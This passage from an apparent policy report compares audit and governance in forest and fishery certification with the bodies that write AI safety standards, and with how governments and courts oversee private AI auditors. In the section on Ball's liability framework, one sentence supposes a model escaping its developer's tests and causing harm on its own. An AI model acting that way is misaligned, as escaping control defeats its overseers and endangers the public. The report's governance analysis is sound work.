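Long relationships between auditors and suppliers also seem to cause problems. The certifier Preferred by Nature cites a study of supplier audits by Short and colleagues (2015), in which audit teams reported fewer violations if they included someone who had audited the same supplier before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer.

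Ontario shows that forest audits can work when the company being audited doesn't choose the auditor. For the province's publicly owned forests, a committee hires independent auditors and pays them from a trust fund, which forest companies finance through charges on timber. At FSC's 2017 assembly, speakers suggested borrowing parts of this system. But Ontario owns the forests and can require the audits.

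The certifiers have a reasonable defence. *Can CBs deliver independent audits* (Coe, 2017) was written for Rainforest Alliance, then an FSC certifier. Coe said that FSC already makes certifiers rotate individual auditors, and that Rainforest Alliance mixed its own staff with contractors and judged staff on quality instead of client retention. She also disputed the claim that companies choose mainly on price. A forest company may prefer a certifier that knows the local trees, laws and languages, and random assignment could send it one that doesn't.

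After the 2017 debate, Preferred by Nature described another danger of centralising the choice of auditor. If a single office assigned every auditor, a corrupt or incompetent official there could damage the whole system, whereas at present one corrupt relationship affects one certificate.

Rotating individual auditors doesn't answer the main criticism, because the new auditor works for the same firm, which still needs the client. The objections about cost and expertise are more serious, but FSC could test them by picking one country with several certifiers, letting ASI assign them to half the certified forests at random, and comparing the two halves. FSC has relatively few forest-management certificates, so the trial would be small and might need several years to give a clear answer, but FSC would still learn more from it than from another discussion at a general assembly.

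### Stricter auditors, fewer forests

Unlike the companies in Gujarat, FSC's companies can leave, and Isman's model accounts for this. Each year in the model, certifiers first set their prices. Forest companies then decide whether to seek a certificate and from which certifier, knowing roughly how strict each one is. Finally, the certifier audits the forest and reports some share of the violations, which the company must pay to correct.

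Suppose 100 FSC-certified forests each correct three faults a year, or 300 in total. Stricter audits raise the number to five per forest, but 20 forests leave and no longer correct faults for FSC, so the total is 400. If the audits become so strict that each forest must correct eight faults and only 30 stay, the total drops to 240.

Isman found the same hump shape in her estimates. Raising the minimum strictness improved the overall result for increases of up to about 250 per cent. If that is roughly right, FSC is far from the point at which tougher audits would do more harm than good. Companies will leave if audits get tougher, but that doesn't justify the present leniency.

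She also simulated what would happen if ASI suspended the most lenient certifier. Participation fell by almost 6 per cent, but overall quality rose by 2.5 per cent. Forest companies and certifiers lost nearly $1 million between them, and she put the net benefit to society at about $23 million. This last figure relies on surveys of what FSC certification is worth to consumers, and people often say they would pay more than they do.

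Less than half of the change came from the higher minimum standard itself. A suspension also forces the certifier's clients to move to another certifier. Some give up their certificates because moving is expensive, while others end up with a much stricter certifier than they needed. FSC could probably keep more of these forests certified by making transfers cheaper.

"Quality" in the model means the number of violations that auditors report and companies then correct, not the condition of trees or wildlife. The model also treats each certifier's general strictness as roughly fixed, whereas auditors in Gujarat became more honest when their incentives changed. Random assignment might therefore achieve more than Isman's simulated suspensions, but it might also drive away more companies.

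In 2014 FSC tightened its rules to require certified forests to preserve at least 80 per cent of their intact forest landscapes. Isman and her co-authors compared forest concessions (areas a company has the right to log) with and without such landscapes. In Russia, concessions with them became less likely to get or keep a certificate. The researchers found signs that the rule helped conserve intact landscapes in certified forests, but no reduction in tree cover loss within them. Motion 45 is meant to replace such thresholds.

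### The two motions of 2025

Motion 26, reproduced in ATIBT's *Renforcement de l'expertise, de la surveillance et de la responsabilité des auditeurs* (2025), would have strengthened the checks on auditors without changing who pays them. Auditors would have needed expertise in the subject they assessed, whether forestry, wildlife or labour, and experience of the region if the risk was high. Certifiers would have had to vet and train their subcontractors and regularly compare their judgements with one another. FSC would have had a bigger role in governing ASI and made ASI's evaluations and suspensions of certifiers more transparent.

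The association said that generalist auditors and badly trained subcontractors were common, especially in countries that produce tropical timber. In a flyer for members, *Strengthening FSC Auditor Expertise, Oversight and Accountability* (2025), ATIBT promised that the requirements would vary with size and risk and would not create unnecessary costs.

The motion failed in the economic chamber. Members must also have voted down Motion 25, "Ensuring & Strengthening Integrity in FSC Certification", because FSC lists it neither among the motions that passed nor among those that never came to a vote. FSC shows its text only to members, and no public account gives the vote by chamber.

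Robinson mentions that staff of the certifier he heads took part in the voting, but not how they voted on these two motions. Certifiers are also prominent when rules are being drafted. When FSC consulted the public on its general rules for certifiers, 98 people and organisations replied (FSC, 2025). Certifiers were the largest group, with 27 replies, and only seven replies came from Africa. Certifiers' comments are useful because they know the rules best, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

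The assembly did little for outsiders with a grievance, either. Members rejected motion 28, on the Remedy Framework, by the same elimination, and never voted on motion 29, on complaints.

### Do certified forests do better?

Even a perfect audit is of little use if the standard doesn't help the forest. To find out whether a standard helps, researchers estimate what would have happened to a certified forest without its certificate, usually by comparing it with similar uncertified forests.

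In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and used satellite data to compare how deforestation changed in each group after certification. They found no effect distinguishable from zero. Certification could still have a small benefit, since satellites detect cleared land much better than careful logging, but buyers can't cite the Mexican results as evidence that the label reduces deforestation.

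Most studies of this type have reached similar results, according to Isman's review. One exception is Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), who studied Indonesian Borneo and estimated that certification cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification may have a larger effect where more forest would otherwise have been cleared.

The evidence on wildlife is more favourable. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 474 camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, seven with FSC certificates and seven without. The cameras recorded mammals over 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions, and mammals between 30 and 100 kilograms 2.5 times as often.

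A plausible reason for such a large difference is that logging roads let hunters into the forest, and certified companies are supposed to close old roads, control vehicles and provide workers with other sources of meat. A satellite image of tree cover would show none of this, so the study doesn't contradict the results from Mexico.

But the cameras recorded only one period, and there was no count from before certification. If the certified companies had always managed their land better, or had started with more elephants, the comparison would overstate FSC's effect. The researchers chose concessions in similar landscapes to reduce this problem, but with seven certified and seven uncertified concessions, they couldn't rule it out. Zwerts is also the FSC member who drafted motion 45. That doesn't make the photographs less reliable, but a study by people outside FSC would be a useful check.

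### Do certified fish stocks do better?

In *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2012), some of whom worked for MSC, compared 45 certified fish stocks with 179 uncertified ones. They found that 74 per cent of the certified stocks and 44 per cent of the uncertified ones were above the size that produces the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch a fishery can take year after year. Over ten years, certified stocks had grown by an average of 46 per cent and uncertified ones by 9 per cent.

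Healthy stocks are easier to certify, so certified stocks would look better than others even if MSC changed nothing. Much of the ten-year growth also came before certification. The researchers then compared certified fisheries with a more similar group, those that had gone through MSC's confidential pre-assessment and decided not to continue. Certified stocks were fished at 67 per cent of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield, and the others at 92 per cent. This again shows that certified fisheries are better, which is useful to a shopper, but not that certification improved them.

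Froese and Proelss (2012) were much more critical in *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, calculating that 31 per cent of the MSC-certified stocks with available data were overfished and still subject to overfishing. Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "overfished". They applied the term to any stock below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, whereas MSC allows for stocks that fluctuate around that size and reserves the term for much lower levels. Both results can be true, because certified stocks were healthier on average but a substantial minority fell short of what many shoppers would expect.

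### The people the schemes are meant to protect

None of these studies measured the effects on villages beside the forests or on crews on the boats. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined how such schemes affect people, and it covered 40 international schemes, including FSC and MSC. It was produced by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent about a decade studying schemes in which companies and campaigners share power.

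MSI Integrity concluded that such schemes do not effectively hold companies to account for abuses, protect people's rights or provide remedies. Few gave the affected people a place on their governing bodies. MSI Integrity also criticised their methods of detecting abuses and found little evidence that they had improved people's lives. It did think they could help build trust and get companies and campaigners to talk.

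The review is strongest on how the schemes are set up, because anyone can check who sits on a board or who may file a complaint. Its evidence on results is weaker because it relied largely on the schemes' own documents and existing research. A lack of evidence that a scheme helps people is not evidence that it fails them, though the schemes have had decades and substantial budgets to commission research on whether they help. FSC does better than many of the 40 schemes on formal representation, so a verdict on the whole group may be too harsh on FSC's voting system and about right on its remedies.

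### Separating the chambers from everything else

The impact studies compare certified forests and fisheries with uncertified ones. Certification combines a written standard, yearly audits, access to certain buyers and a complaints procedure. If elephants do better in a certified concession, the cause could be a rule about roads that a government agency might have written just as well. None of the studies isolates the effect of FSC's chambers or MSC's appeals.

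The effect of FSC's chambers is especially hard to study because every FSC forest comes under the same voting system. Researchers could compare FSC with its rival PEFC, but the two also differ in their standards and in what they publish about audits. They could also compare FSC with MSC, but MSC certifies fisheries rather than forests.

Appeals are easier to study. MSC replaced most of its hearings with investigations by ASI in February 2025, so researchers could compare the conditions that fisheries received in objection cases from before and after the change, and later the state of the stocks. Nobody appears to have done this yet, and with only a few objections a year, it would take some time to collect enough cases.

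## Who writes AI safety standards today, and to whom do they answer?

National standards bodies, company associations, a start-up with an insurance business, experts appointed by the European Union (EU) and the AI companies themselves all write AI safety rules, and they deal with different dangers. No organisation in AI has a position like that of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) or the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which each own a label for one kind of product.

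Formal standards committees write most of the rules that could keep a hospital's screening software from wrongly rejecting a nurse's job application. But the rules that could keep criminals from using a powerful AI model to attack a town's water supply come mostly from the company that built the model.

### One country, one vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for products ranging from screw threads to medical devices. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, dates from 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany, and each participating country has one vote. Under the ISO and IEC directives, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so if 32 countries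 vote, nine can block it.

Companies and campaign groups have no vote of their own. They join a national committee, usually for a fee, and try to influence the position their country takes.

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. It describes how a company that builds or uses AI should manage it, including who is responsible, how the company assesses risks and what records it keeps. As with FSC, a company can get a certificate from a certifier that it chooses and pays. A national accreditation body accredits the certifier, as ASI does for FSC. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, including their auditors' knowledge of AI. FSC can block a dishonest company from its system, but ISO has no contract with certificate holders and takes no part in certification.

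A 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures. It doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

Only national bodies can appeal against SC 42's decisions, so the nurse has no equivalent of an MSC objection. She would also struggle to find out who took part. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reports that SC 42's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The most recent count of ISO participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find was from 2004, when NGOs made up 3 per cent. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, says that campaign groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part in AI standards.

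### Europe's committee is late

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and sets general requirements for it, such as risk management and human oversight. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail through their joint committee, JTC 21. If the European Commission accepts the result as a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

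By late 2026, the Commission had accepted one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work on a high-risk system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Commission announced in October that it had listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

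A list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows these standards still in development after EN 18286 came out:

- risk management
- logging, transparency and human oversight, in three parts
- cybersecurity
- bias

The nurse's software provider can follow a European standard for managing its procedures, but the standard on bias, which matters more to her, isn't finished.

CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver all the standards, and the Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU presentation. CEN's *prEN 18282* lists 27 August 2025 as the date the cybersecurity draft was due out for comment. It went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The EU has since postponed the duties themselves to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU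 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the late standards were one reason.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if countries had supported it at the earlier public comment stage, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

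The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because the final vote lets countries judge how the committee dealt with their comments. A small group of already active experts is also likely to favour organisations that can afford to keep someone active all the time. But delay also leaves the nurse without the law's protection from bad screening software until the duties apply. Despite the new option, EN 18286 went through a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

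### Outsiders without a vote

National bodies also hold the votes in JTC 21. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries have 12 weeks to vote and send comments during the public comment stage. Anyone can comment through a national body. This is longer than the 15 working days that MSC gives objectors, but the nurse would be commenting on a draft, with no right to a ruling on her comments.

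EU law gives four organisations a place in the standard-setting process to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. None of them can vote, but they have some influence over the work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness.

The EU also funds them. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its yearly grants averaged €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants cover all their standards work, from toys to lifts, and only part goes to AI. The Commission says the grants mostly offset the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory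 says the money is often insufficient, and one NGO expert told it that getting access to documents took nine months.

Neither FSC nor MSC regularly gets public money to pay its critics in this way, so the grants are an advantage of the European system. But ETUC's staff could attend every meeting and win the argument, and the national delegations could still vote against them.

### Counting the experts

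CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom their colleagues had named in posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. It identified 143 people:

- 54 worked for companies (38 per cent)
- 24 worked for consultancies (17 per cent)
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent)
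- 13 came from civil society (9 per cent)

The report doesn't break down the remaining 29 people, or 20 per cent. Its headline figure of 55 per cent for industry combines the companies and the consultancies.

The sample is incomplete. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, and ITU later put the number above 300. The method may also overcount consultants, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning the committee on LinkedIn, while a union official gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others, but that seems doubtful given this difference in incentives.

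In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry still had a majority, and said that technical standards need industry's knowledge. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had sent out in March 2025.

Membership may have changed between the two counts, but they could also disagree because of how the consultants were classified. If all 24 had described themselves as independent, only 54 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would count as industry, and the other 89, or 62 per cent, would not. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on whether consultants represent the clients who pay them. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't check how many experts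 replied or how the consultants classified themselves.

Neither count shows that most participants come from a few American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, together about 8 per cent of its sample. More than half of the company representatives were European.

### Many delegations, one employer

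Big companies probably get their advantage from the national delegations. A company with offices only in Germany can join DIN, the German standards body, while a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office and promote the same position in all of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

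Companies are also well represented on the few national AI committees that publish their membership lists. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A national official said that about twenty people follow the work in practice, and at most five write the standards.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed on, which limits what the employer can gain. But the head also helps form that position, and usually has more time for it than anyone else.

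The big companies lost at least one important dispute. American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee. Many of them would already have known it well, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. But 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh harm to people against profit.

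The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the work by more than a year. The outcome suggests that companies can't simply dictate a European standard when a public authority has to approve it. It is less informative about the other drafts, where weak wording may be harder to spot than a wrong definition of risk.

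### Names and minutes

The nurse can't read JTC 21's minutes or find out who employs its experts. The Commission says even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

When participants use information that isn't in the official minutes, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without that person's consent. The Commission reproduces the full sentence, but Corporate Europe Observatory's quotation leaves out both conditions. Rules like this are common in confidential meetings and help people speak freely, but this one is a problem because the minutes are secret too.

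Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for the same openness as in the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that these groups' conflict-of-interest rules would keep out companies that sell AI, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, so publishing free drafts could well reduce their sales. Publishing a list of experts and their employers would be very unlikely to reduce sales, and it wouldn't exclude anyone.

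In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission in November for more transparency in how these standards are developed. Her inquiry is accountability in Bovens's sense, since the Commission had to explain itself and she judged the answer. However, CEN and CENELEC do not answer to her because they are private bodies.

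### Older rules on balance and appeals

Formal standards bodies have had procedural rules for decades. In 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to developing countries. The principles matter commercially because WTO members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

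The WTO principles for international standards are mainly about fairness between countries. A standards body should be open to every WTO member and shouldn't favour any country's suppliers. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, can satisfy this even if every delegation consists of company employees, because the principles don't require it to include those affected by AI, such as a nurse or a town.

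American rules are more specific about interests within a country. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Under the circular, the bodies behind such standards should be open, balance interests, follow due process, have an appeals process and decide by consensus, defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The circular can't force private bodies to do any of this, but it influences them because many want the government to use their standards.

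The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards, and only accredited organisations can produce an "American National Standard". Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, which it can enforce, these organisations must let anyone directly and materially affected by a standard take part, must not set fees that are an undue barrier, and must consider and answer comments.

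ANSI's rules also say that no single interest category should have more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or more than half on other committees. A typical committee has at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest. FSC's three chambers are similar to these categories, but FSC fixes each group's share of the votes, while ANSI limits each group's share of the seats.

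JTC 21 isn't subject to ANSI's rules. If all companies formed one category, it would exceed ANSI's one-third limit, since companies make up 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, excluding consultants. But ANSI's categories separate companies that sell a product from those that buy it. A software firm and a hospital that uses its screening tool would be in different groups, and both groups might stay under a third, though a nurse at the hospital has different interests from either.

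An affected person can appeal within the organisation that wrote the standard and then to ANSI, which can withdraw its approval. The appeal must concern procedure, so ANSI's reviewers can decide that a committee ignored a serious comment, but not that the committee chose an unsafe limit. Adjudicators at MSC are similarly restricted, although they can examine how a certifier scored a particular fishery.

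### What companies write together

Formal standards are slow to develop, and ITU notes that faster, unofficial industry frameworks have appeared alongside them. These frameworks matter more for the most powerful models, because JTC 21's standards are for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and ISO/IEC 42001 barely addresses whether a model could help someone attack a water supply.

The Frontier Model Forum works directly on dangers of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it, and only companies that develop frontier models can join. It has published reports on testing models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. Its members have also agreed to share information on vulnerabilities and threats.

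The forum's reports can become the usual practice that regulators and courts compare companies with. That is a reason to ask it for votes and appeals, even though it doesn't certify anyone or claim to write formal standards. The people best placed to write about frontier safety mostly work for its member companies, and the public is better off if they publish what they know. Outsiders can read the reports, but they can't see which stricter proposals the members rejected.

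MLCommons has a wide membership of companies, universities and other organisations. It began with tests of how fast computers run AI, and in December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades how a chatbot responds to thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and weapons. It keeps the prompts for the official test secret so that developers can't train their models on them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to trust MLCommons to choose fair prompts. Some of the companies that pay it membership fees build the models that AILuminate grades.

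AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling refunds. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025. An outside auditor checks an agent against requirements in areas such as security, safety and reliability, and a company whose agent passes can more easily get insurance against the agent's mistakes.

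FSC loses little money directly if a certified forest turns out to be badly run. An insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, so it has a financial reason to want a strict standard and an honest audit. If AIUC arranges insurance that other firms underwrite, its incentive is weaker, though those firms would presumably stop working with it after too many claims.

This incentive applies only to losses that a policy covers. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund and the customer never complains, the insurer pays nothing. A policy also has a maximum payout, so an insurer has no direct reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that amount or a thousand times. AIUC consults outside experts on the standard, but AIUC itself decides on the text. Neither it nor the other two bodies appears to offer the public an independent appeal.

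### The Code of Practice

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act provides for a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

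Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions in an early consultation. Participants could comment on each draft, but the companies whose models the code covers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that these companies would do most of the work. It later published a report with LobbyControl, a German campaign group. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes their conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on".

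The separate workshops gave the companies better access, but the prediction went too far, since the independent chairs kept control of the text. Questioning the developers closely also had a practical purpose, because a rule on testing models is useless if nobody can carry it out. Minutes of the workshops would have let outsiders check whether the companies were explaining technical problems or bargaining for weaker rules.

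Participants had no vote on the code. The chairs decided what to accept, and the Commission and EU governments then judged whether the result was adequate. Each company could choose whether to sign. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

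The safety chapter requires signatories with the most powerful models to write their own Safety and Security Frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The company chooses who fills these roles, can use its own staff, and describes the arrangement in its framework.

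### A policy that the company can rewrite

Several frontier developers had published safety frameworks before the code existed. A typical framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These frameworks address the threat to the town's water supply more directly than any ISO standard does, and they are also the easiest to change.

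Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause development if a model's dangers exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models.

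There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful developers may end up with the most powerful models. A weak promise that a company can keep is also better than a stronger one it would break under pressure. But competition puts the same pressure on every safety rule that costs money, so a company could use this argument to drop any of them.

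The procedure is a separate problem from the merits. FSC would need a majority in all three chambers to drop a rule of similar importance. MSC took years and several public consultations to revise its fisheries standard. Anthropic could make this change through its own management and board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. This gives Anthropic an internal check that most companies lack, but the trustees don't answer to the town either.

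Publishing the policy had some value, because journalists could compare the two versions and report what had been removed. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code must also send updates of their frameworks to the AI Office. The Office can ask about a change, but the developer doesn't need its permission to make one.

### The answers compared

| Body or document | Who decides | Who can appeal | What the public can see | Who pays |
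|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | National bodies | Finished standards, for a price | National bodies, buyers of standards, experts' employers |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies | No independent appeal for the public | Drafts open for comment, but no minutes or list of experts | As above, plus EU grants |
| ANSI-accredited committees | Members from several interest categories | Anyone directly and materially affected, on procedure | Drafts open for comment | Mostly members and buyers of standards |
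| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No public route | Reports | Member companies |
| MLCommons | The consortium and its members | No public route | Methods and grades, but not the official prompts | Mostly member companies |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, after consulting experts | No public route | The standard | Investors and companies seeking certificates or insurance |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, then the Commission and EU governments | No appeal on the text | Drafts, final text, list of signatories | The EU, and participants for their own time |
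| Company safety frameworks | The company | Nobody outside it | Whatever the company publishes | The company |

None of the private bodies can fine anyone. A certifier can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an insurer can refuse cover, and MLCommons can publish a bad grade. These measures hurt only if customers care about them, as with the FSC label. A developer that breaks its own framework may face nothing worse than bad publicity, unless a public authority intervenes.

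## What control do governments and courts have over private AI standards and auditors?

Governments can license private AI auditors and give legal weight to their work, and courts can order developers or auditors to pay for harm. Much of this control exists in law but is not yet in practice. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but the state has until 2028 to write the rules for one and until 2029 to set up the register for the other. Both laws grew out of an older debate about whether governments should let private firms do the regulating.

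### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that private organisations compete to regulate AI. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. In their model, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which work out how to achieve that result. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators.

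A government could limit how often screening software, like the kind that might wrongly reject a nurse, turns away qualified applicants. One private regulator might test each product on thousands of invented CVs, while another might monitor real hiring decisions. The software company would pick whichever regulator was cheaper or easier to work with. The government would run its own checks and could suspend the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

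Clark and Hadfield argue that private regulators could attract money and engineers that public agencies can't. They suggest that OpenAI's safety and policy team could leave to become a regulatory start-up. Oversight would also be easier for a government, which might have to watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The main objection is that the regulators would compete by being lenient. They are supposed to compete only on cost and convenience, because all of them must achieve the results the government sets. But a company would also like a regulator that overlooks its faults, and Isman's study of FSC suggests that companies will pay extra for one. Clark and Hadfield accept this danger, but reply that the government must measure results itself and be ready to revoke licences, and that regulators would have a reason to expose a rival that cheats.

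Governments often fail to supervise the private bodies they rely on. From 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied some of its financial rules to the ratings of approved credit-rating agencies, but it didn't supervise the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits over wrong ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods. By then so many rules relied on the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe.

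The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft manufacturers choose and manage the staff who did much of its safety checking. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2015, government investigators had reported that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work and had reviewed only 9 of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield would have removed Boeing's conflict of interest by giving the checking to an independent firm. But an inspector with that workload couldn't have supervised an independent firm properly either.

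Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about the auditing of medical device manufacturers. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private firm, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies will join such a system, but it doesn't show that the system makes devices safer, which Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge.

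The proposal suits recruitment software better than it suits a model that could help criminals attack a town's water supply. A competitive market needs many customers, as Clark and Hadfield point out, but only a few companies train frontier models. A regulator with two clients would depend heavily on keeping both. The government also needs a measurable result to judge regulators by. It can count the qualified nurses whom recruitment software rejected, but if no such attack on a water supply has happened, it can't use the number of attacks to tell a careful regulator from a careless one.

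### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this model but makes it optional. A public commission would license private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them for a certificate and yearly audits. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for harm) over its customers' misuse of its models.

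If criminals used a certified model to attack a town's water supply, the town could win damages from the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The town could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer's own tests and done the damage without a customer's involvement.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he argues that a company selling something as general as intelligence can't be responsible for everything people do with it. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real AI safety standards, case by case, after accidents. By his figures, only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, which makes lawsuits an inefficient way to help them.

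Ball proposes to discourage leniency by making a body's clients share the consequences of each other's mistakes. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient body and B's model causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the body's licence. A then loses its legal protection as well, so it has a reason to choose a stricter body from the start.

This is clever, but it works only if A believes the commission would revoke a licence. There are so few frontier developers that revoking one licence could immediately expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might well hesitate, as they did with the rating agencies.

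The proposal would also shield the developer from a lawsuit by the town. The town isn't a member of any standards body and has no contract with the developer, so suing may be its only way to make the developer answer for its conduct. A court is a clear example of what Bovens calls a forum, and it can order payment. Ball's commission would supervise the private bodies on the public's behalf, but he gives the town no part in its proceedings. He accepts that lawmakers could soften the protection, for example by limiting it to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

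### How California's bill lost its legal shield

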